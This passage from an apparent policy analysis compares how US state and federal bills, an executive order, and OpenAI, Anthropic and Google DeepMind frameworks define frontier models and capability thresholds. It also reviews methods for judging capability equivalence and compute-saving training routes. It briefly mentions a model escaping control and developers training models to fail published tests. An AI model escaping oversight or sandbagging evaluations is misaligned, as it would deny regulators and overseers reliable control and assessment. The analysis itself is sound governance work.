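### The performance clause in California's SB 1047

In May 2024, California's Senate tried a different equivalence clause in its version of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models (the most advanced models of their time). The bill, as reprinted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The bill compared performance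 on benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance.

Because this clause specified 2024, it compared every later model with those of that year, whereas Article 3(64) of the EU Act compares each model with the best of its own time. At the rate of algorithmic improvement mentioned earlier, a training run of about 6×10^24 operations in 2027 would match one of 10^26 in 2024 and fall under the clause. The clause would therefore have covered models trained with less and less compute without anyone amending it.

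The clause still had a weakness because it tied performance to compute. A model qualified if it was trained with "a quantity of computing power sufficiently large" to make the performance likely. The developer of a distilled model could argue that the computing power was modest and that the performance came from the stronger model whose outputs it had used. A court might well reject that argument, since the clause was evidently meant to catch capable models of any size, but a shorter clause that left out compute would have avoided it. The test of "general performance" would also have missed a specialist model such as D.

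The phrase "could reasonably be expected" avoided the need to wait for test results, which is one problem with capability thresholds. A developer could forecast a model's capabilities before training and be held to a standard of reasonableness.

Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance clause and added a cost floor, so a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A separate provision covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

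The change meant that the definition would cover fewer models over time instead of more. The performance clause had widened the law because it was an alternative to the compute threshold, while the cost floor narrowed it by adding a condition. At 2024 prices the floor excluded nobody, since a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper, and if prices halved, a $150 million training run would cost $75 million and the resulting model would no longer be covered, though it would be just as capable. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

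### State laws since SB 1047

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law and has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition of a frontier model has no performance or equivalence clause, so a model trained with a total of 9×10^25 operations falls outside it regardless of what the model can do.

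Capability becomes relevant at a later stage, in the heavier duties for "large frontier developers". These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk by its outcome, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The legislature set the compute figure and defined the harm, but left each company to set the capability thresholds.

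SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply to it, which favours thresholds based on training compute. Any change to the definitions needs a new statute.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature's June 2025 version combined that figure with a minimum cost of $100 million, as SB 1047 did, and had a separate clause on distilled models. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, with a $500 million revenue test. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute that her federal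 bill would displace.

### Federal proposals and a classified threshold

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as SB 53, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do, but capability matters only once a model meets this definition. Large frontier developers, meaning those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must identify thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also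 have an outside organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate.

The bill also contains something close to a risk threshold. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of both. The acceptable risk therefore depends on the benefits, whereas aviation has a fixed limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. A model with large enough benefits could pass at almost any level of risk, and a company that estimates its own model's benefits has a strong incentive to overstate them.

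An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute figure but not lower it. The bill requires the official to set it so that it includes the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Yet if more efficient algorithms allow dangerous models to appear at 10^25 operations, the right response is to lower the figure, which only Congress could do. The drafters presumably allowed only increases because they feared that the law would come to cover ordinary models as computing became cheap. The bill's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it also applies only to frontier models as defined by compute, so it could stop system A but not system B.

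*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte, to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Such a rule would be hard to classify as one about capability or one about construction, because self-improvement is both an ability of the model that does the building and a way the resulting model is made.

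Even the definition of a model can make a rule depend on how a system is built. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft by the same two representatives, defines an AI model as a set of parameter values calculated "through a machine learning process on training data". This matches Harding and Sharadin's choice to count only the trained network. But if a duty depends on what "the model" can do, a company could argue that system C's abilities do not count because they belong to its tools and its 200 attempts.

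Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went to the other extreme in September 2026, when they announced a planned ban on "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the summary of their bill covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. This definition refers only to what a system can do, not to how it is built, but it leaves the required level of capability unclear. "Human" could mean an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and the first half of the definition does not even require a system to surpass people. Nor could anyone safely test whether a system can overthrow a government. A court could perhaps work with such vagueness if the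 consequence were a duty to file a report, but it would have more difficulty applying a permanent ban.

#### Executive Order 14409

The public does not know the level of the only federal threshold in use that depends on tested capability. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes the determination. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

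The order words its threshold purely in terms of capability. It names a single ability, calls for tests of it, and leaves out parameters, data and training compute. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and the agencies have not published a definition. They finalised the testing framework in August, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the White House does not plan to publish the details. It also cites Politico's sources as saying that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. If so, testing would also depend on a model's price and its developer's nationality, and a cheap model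 as capable as system A could go untested.

Publishing a capability test would show a developer what to train its model to fail, and it might point attackers to the weaknesses that most worry the government. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for classified tests but not for a classified threshold. For decades, export-control rules have published the key length at which encryption software needs a licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She thinks officials could do the same for AI by listing the capabilities that trigger a review. Her comparison is persuasive about the need for notice, since a company can't prepare for a duty without knowing what triggers it. It is weaker about precision, because an ability to attack networks is harder to establish than the length of an encryption key.

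### The developers' own thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same nationally, so the most detailed wording is in company policies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

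Under OpenAI's cybersecurity definitions, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Unlike the laws, OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't mention data, parameters or training compute, and it explicitly counts what a model can do with tools. It still relies heavily on words that need judgement, such as "many" and "hardened", OpenAI's word for well-defended.

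The biological threshold depends on uplift, which is how much better people do with a system than without it. OpenAI rates a model High if it meaningfully helps novices with some basic training to make known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date serves the same purpose as 2024 in SB 1047. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools of its own time, a series of models could each add a little uplift over the last without any of them reaching the threshold.

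METR had to apply OpenAI's self-improvement threshold to GPT-5.6 Sol. At the Critical level, that threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached it: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign is a result rather than an ability, so it can confirm only afterwards that a model has crossed the threshold.

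Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, distinguishes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and its example of a user is a moderately resourced team with expert support. A model may give experts a great deal of help with known weapons and stay below CB-2, so saying that a model "provides uplift" does not show which level it has reached.

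Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. It has the advantage of being numerical, but it measures the progress of a company or an industry. If research doubles in speed after a developer buys more chips, hires more people and adopts a new model, someone has to work out how much of the gain the model caused, as in the harm calculation by Anterola and colleagues.

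Google DeepMind defines a "critical capability level" as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions. In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition of the cyber level includes the same phrase. Expected harm depends on attackers and defences as well as on the model, so these levels are partly risk thresholds, even though the company calls them capability levels. For example, the same model could reach the cyber level one year but not the next if hospitals updated their software in between.

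One of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research is closer to a pure capability. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The cost condition excludes a system that could do the work only with an impractical number of attempts. None of the statutes makes this exclusion.

None of the three companies makes its levels depend on training method, and all three apply the levels using their own tests and judgement. Each company can revise its wording at any time. The table compares the main texts.

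| Text | Covers | Ability | Level | Evidence | Words about construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Models | Tasks that pose serious security risks | "High levels of performance" | None named; temporary test by compute | Broad data, self-supervision, tens of billions of parameters |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose models | None named | That of the most advanced models | Benchmarks, presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or Commission decision | Self-supervision as an example; size, data and compute as evidence |
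| SB 1047, May 2024 | Models | General performance | That of a 10^26 model in 2024 | Common benchmarks | Sufficient computing power |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | Models | None | None | Compute and cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| California SB 53 | Foundation models | Left to large developers | Left to large developers | Compute, then developers' own assessments | Over 10^26 operations, broad data |
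| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | None in the trigger | None in the trigger | Compute | Over 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | Foundation models | Left to large developers | Left to large developers | Compute, then assessments and audits | Over 10^26 operations, broad data |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models | Advanced cyber capabilities | Classified | Classified benchmarks | None in the order |
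| Sanders–Casar proposal | Systems | Human cognition, or dominating humans | "Match or exceed" humans | None named | None |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Models, in places with tools | Biological and chemical, cyber, self-improvement | Described in words, some with a 2021 or 2024 baseline | Company's tests and judgement | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1, CB-2 and research | Models | Help with weapons; faster AI research | Described by user and harm; twofold acceleration | Company's tests and judgement | None |
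| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Models | Several, including weapons, cyber and AI research | Added expected harm, or automation of a research team | Company's tests and judgement | None |

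## Deciding whether two models have the same capability

Article 51 covers models "equivalent" to the most advanced ones, so someone has to decide whether two models match. "The same capability" can mean at least four things. The models may get the same score on a test. They may match on each ability, such as reasoning or recalling facts. They may give the same answers case by case, including the same mistakes. Or they may have the same effect on what people can achieve, so that novices using one do as well as novices using the other.

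Two models can match in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that systems A and D each complete 60 of 100 simulated intrusions. They have the same score but different profiles, because D, the specialist, is poor at almost everything else. They may also have completed different intrusions, with as few as 20 in common. If A explains each step in plain English while D responds only to technical commands, a novice will achieve much more with A.

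### One score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests that the EU could combine a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score and compare it with a reference model's score. The three wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

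Their worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. GPQA-diamond contains questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour to answer. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of fairly simple programming tasks. They also recommend parts of two benchmarks that test models as agents, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, but leave these out of the example.

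They put the results of 33 models into a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They find the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method that computes the weighted combination of columns that varies most across the models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single combination, called the first principal component, captures 69% of the variation in the table. They interpret this component as general capability. The next two components capture 18% and 6%.

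For each benchmark *i*, let m be the average result of the 33 models, s the spread of their results and c the benchmark's coefficient in the first component. A model with result x on each benchmark then has the total

Score = Σ cᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ.

Putting in the numbers from the table gives

Score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25,

where x₁ is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, x₂ its result on GPQA-diamond, x₃ on MATH-level-5 and x₄ on HumanEval. Results enter as fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735, and a model with average results on all four benchmarks scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' results on it are closer together. Once all four benchmarks are on a common scale, each contributes between 23% and 26% of the weight, and Hobbhahn and colleagues note that a simple average would give much the same ranking.

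The regulator sets the threshold by choosing a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an arbitrary example. They say OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

One proposal is to test models in stages, because running every benchmark on every model would be expensive. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out. Those that remain must score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. The developer runs the other benchmarks and calculates the total only for models that pass both stages. The percentages are illustrative.

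The table applies the method to GPT-4o and two invented models, F and G.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | Sets the threshold |
| F | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.01 | Passes every screen and exceeds the threshold |
| G | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.03 | Drops out at the first screen |

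F's total is 2.08 + 1.80 + 1.15 + 1.23 − 5.25, or about 1.01. G's is 1.56 + 1.31 + 1.73 + 1.68 − 5.25, or about 1.03. By the formula, G is slightly more capable than F and both exceed the threshold. But G scored 60% on MMLU-Pro, which ends its assessment before anyone calculates its total, so only F counts as having high-impact capabilities.

The screens therefore affect which models qualify, as well as saving money. In the formula, strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in general knowledge, but the first screen can exclude a model for that weakness alone. A model that scored zero on MMLU-Pro and perfectly on everything else would have a total of 2.30. Screening on MMLU-Pro favours models that know a lot over models that reason well but know less, even when their totals are the same. If a law is meant to cover both kinds, a safer screen would exclude a model only when its results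 so far made it very unlikely to reach the threshold.

No real model in the table has G's problem. Nine of the 33 are at or above GPT-4o's total, and all nine pass the screens. But a rule meant to cover unusual models needs to work for models unlike those in the table.

#### How stable the total is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by adding random errors to the results and comparing the new ranking with the old. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When the errors were typically five percentage points, tau was 0.91, meaning about 4% of model pairs changed order. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and keeping only two benchmarks gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

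These figures support the ranking as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about a threshold, where only the models close to it matter. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Independent errors of typically 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark would shift a model's total by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between the two. A second round of testing could easily reverse their order and, if the threshold lay between them, their legal status. A regulator could report a margin of error and treat models that fall within that margin of the threshold as undecided.

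Faulty elicitation can distort results more than random error does. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from a Chinese company, came third from last in the table because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. A regulator that relied on the table would have treated it as one of the least capable models. Llama 2 7B, a small and older model from Meta, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly higher than o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the data as a proof of concept with many known failures, and they filled in some missing results statistically.

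#### Benchmarks as evidence of sameness

The argument for a single score is that results on different benchmarks are correlated. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which three components explained 97% of the variation between language models, and other work in which machine-learning methods ranked in roughly the same order on different benchmarks. If so, the choice among good benchmarks matters little, and two models with the same total score will probably perform similarly on a new benchmark.

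This argument depends on the models being of similar kinds. The correlations describe the models in the table, most of which had broad training, and may not hold for a model trained in another way. System D breaks into networks but would do badly on MMLU-Pro, so its total would greatly understate its ability to do so. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that benchmarks must match the ability in question, and that coding tests would be of little use in assessing biology. They also aim only to identify models that match the most advanced ones in general capability, not to find dangerous models.

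Their basket of benchmarks is now dated. They recommend replacing a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. In 2025 they already thought that MMLU-Pro might be close to this point and that HumanEval might have reached it. When a benchmark is too easy, two models may both score 98% although one could solve much harder problems, so equal scores are almost no evidence of whether the models have the same capability. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench-verified in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well, partly because some of its problems had been in leading models' training data. In September Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

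Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Because the formula uses the averages and spreads of a particular set of models, totals from different versions of the test are not comparable. To decide whether a model from 2028 matches one from 2025, a regulator would have to run both on the same version, so the older model would still have to be available.

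### Profiles of abilities

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study for the JRC, rejects averages of benchmark scores as a measure of competence because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds. It adds that a ten-point improvement means more when the starting point is 90% than when it is 30%. It proposes measuring several abilities separately to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Regulators could use the same measurements to compare two models.

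*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels. A language model first uses 18 rubrics to rate how much each task demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. A question about what someone falsely believes might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. The full set contains 16,108 tasks from existing benchmarks.

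Next, the tester runs the model on these tasks and works out its success rate at each level of each demand. In the JRC version, the tester leaves out any task that demands more of another ability than of the one being measured, so that weak reading, for example, is not mistaken for weak reasoning. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if it succeeds at about half the level 4 tasks for logical reasoning, its ability in that area is 4. The results for all the abilities form its profile.

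A model's ability profile can explain a failure that isn't apparent from its average ability. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. A second model with abilities of 2, 4, 1 and 2 has the same average, 2.25, but it meets every demand and should have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

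The rubrics also cover features that make a task easier or harder without changing the ability it needs, such as volume. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time, although each sum is as easy as before. Another feature is how unusual the task is, because a model may have memorised the answers to common ones. Rating unusualness helps with ordinary contamination of the training data, but not with system E, which could have memorised the solution to a very unusual task.

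#### What profiles reveal about routes

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that different ways of building a model improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on the model's size. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering were stronger in logical and quantitative reasoning, learning, abstraction and social understanding. Two developers who build their models differently could therefore reach the same total score with models that have noticeably different strengths.

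Whether a comparison shows this depends on which abilities it includes. To make testing cheaper, Burden and colleagues reduce the profile to four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has an average ability of 3.68 across these areas, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 3.73. By this measure the two models look almost the same, although the Llama model is nearly 60 times larger.

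But the four areas leave out knowledge, where model size matters most, so these averages don't show that the small model knows as much biology as the large one. Knowledge may be the most important part of the profile for a threshold on help with biological weapons.

Which models pass also depends on the exact threshold. Both models would pass at 3.5 and fail at 4.0, but only the larger would pass at 3.7. Burden and colleagues also compared the ordinary average with two others that penalise a weak area more heavily. The choice of average made little difference for these models, whose abilities were fairly balanced, but it would matter more for a specialist such as system D. Burden and colleagues also considered requiring a minimum in each area, or in three areas out of four, which would exclude D.

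Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could do a task at level 3. That would give some meaning to a legal standard such as matching human ability, but it is hard at the top of the scale, because checking that one person in 100,000 can do a task would take a sample of about 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on easier tasks and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest ones.

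The main evidence for profiles is that they predict results on new tasks. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that predictions from these ratings were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. It also reports that one model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one, so "good at reasoning" means little unless the difficulty is stated. A profile also doesn't depend on which other models the tester has studied, so it could serve as a fixed standard, unlike the first principal component.

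An ability figure describes only the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose two models both have an ability of 4, but at level 5 one succeeds 20% of the time and the other 1%. An attacker who can try repeatedly would much prefer the first. For dangerous tasks, a regulator would need to compare success rates across all difficulty levels. It is also uncertain how well ratings of benchmark questions predict success at long tasks such as an intrusion.

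### The same answers case by case

In a third JRC study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who modifies a model that already complies with the AI Act. They ask how much the model's behaviour must change before it counts as a different model. They argue that there is no objective answer and leave the threshold to policymakers, but they describe two ways to measure the change.

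One compares the profiles of the original and the modified model. They recommend adding up the differences in each area, ignoring whether they are improvements or losses:

d = Σ |original abilityᵢ − modified abilityᵢ|.

An alternative to summing the differences is to take only the largest one. If a modification raises a model's ability by 0.2 in each of the four areas, the sum is 0.8 and the largest difference is 0.2. If it instead raises ability in only one area by 0.8, both are 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it counts every change and because successive modifications in the same direction add up. For a threshold on a dangerous capability, the largest difference may be more useful, since one ability can be enough to cause harm.

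Neither measure would detect a change outside the four areas. If a developer fine-tuned a model on information about biological weapons without altering its general reasoning, the distance between the two profiles could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that such fine-tuning could affect whether a model poses systemic risk, but their framework isn't designed to determine whether it does. They also note that a modified model may keep its abilities but acquire different propensities, and so pose a different level of risk.

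The other way is to compare answers to individual questions. They suggest a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The similarity score is 1 when the models always choose the same answer with full confidence, and 0 when they agree no more than independent models would.

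Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong. Expected agreement is therefore about 65.3%. The table shows how CAPA varies with the mistakes they make.

| The two models' mistakes | Observed agreement | CAPA |
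|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1.00 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 80% | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 60% | −0.15 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, and the models could even have identical profiles in all three cases if they succeed at the same rate at each level of difficulty. Conversely, a modified model's estimated ability could rise a lot even though few of its answers change. This would happen if it gave the same answers as the original up to a certain level of difficulty and did much better just above it.

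Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for the AI Act because general-purpose models do a wide range of tasks and CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Requiring identical answers would be far too strict a test for a capability threshold. Two systems that can each break into 80 out of 100 networks are equally worrying even if they fail at different ones, though an attacker with both might get into all 100.

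Case-by-case agreement matters more when a developer wants to reuse evidence. If a modified model behaves like the original on almost every question, the original's safety tests probably still apply, but they may not if the two models only have the same success rate, because the modified one could fail on questions the original got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues also report a finding by Goel and colleagues that a model used as a judge is biased towards models that answer as it does. A regulator that used one model to check another would therefore need to know how similar their answers were.

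### The same effect on people

Uplift measures only how much a model helps people. If novices achieve as much with a small distilled model as with a very large one, the two models have the same capability by this measure, regardless of their benchmark scores. This makes uplift attractive for thresholds on weapons, where the concern is what people might do with a model's help.

The comparison needs a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because an exact copy of a dangerous model would show no uplift if compared with the original. Uplift also depends on the user. A model that is useless to an expert may help a beginner a great deal, while one that assumes technical knowledge may greatly help an expert but be useless to a beginner.

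The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public such trial on practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

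Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with language models making success much less likely, having no effect, or making it more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

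Other results were more favourable to the models. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of this group than of the other reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The same statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. But Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

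A regulator can't tell from this interval whether the models gave any uplift. If its threshold were a doubling of success, it also couldn't tell whether the models had reached it, because the interval includes 2. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof, since a developer couldn't show that uplift was below 2 and a regulator couldn't show that it was above 2. The trial does make a very large average effect unlikely. If a law applied only to models that made novices ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the trial would be good evidence that these models, used in this way, did not meet the threshold.

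Even that conclusion may not extend to newer models or more skilful users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because better models, interfaces and automated laboratory tools could increase the effect. About 40% of the participants who had language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Poor elicitation may partly explain the weak result, though on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not do better.

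Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, on which leading models had outperformed experts, but the models gave novices only modest help. They suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't do. Two models with equal benchmark scores could therefore differ in uplift if one is better at explaining things to beginners. The trial couldn't show such a difference, because participants were free to switch between models.

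A trial that compared two models directly would have to be much larger. Suppose about 20% of novices succeed with either model, and a regulator wants to show that the true rates differ by no more than five percentage points. By the usual formula, the trial would need nearly 1,400 people per model to have a 90% chance of showing this at the conventional 5% error level. Hong and colleagues had about 77 people per group and published their results six months after their trial ended.

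## Ways of training a model to the same capability with less computation

Systems A and B both pass the intrusion test, but training A took nearly 40 times as much computation as training B. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how a developer can save training computation by fine-tuning an existing model, using it to teach another, enlarging it, or using more computation at run time. For each method, the paper proposes a change in how laws count computation. Developers also save computation by using better algorithms and data, and by training a model on narrow specialist data.

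### Better algorithms and data

A developer can reach the same performance with fewer operations by using a better network design, a better method of adjusting the weights, or cleaner training data. Researchers usually express the rate of progress as the factor by which the computation needed for a given performance falls each year. A FLOP count does not reflect these improvements.

Estimates of how quickly the required computation falls differ widely. The standard one comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the pre-training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to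 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of 6. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is the capability score, F the training computation, k the gain in capability from more computation, and b the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models and that k averaged 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

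The weak point is k, because Ho and colleagues had to estimate it from models that differed in computation but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached that level by each date. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year.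 A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, is about 60-fold.

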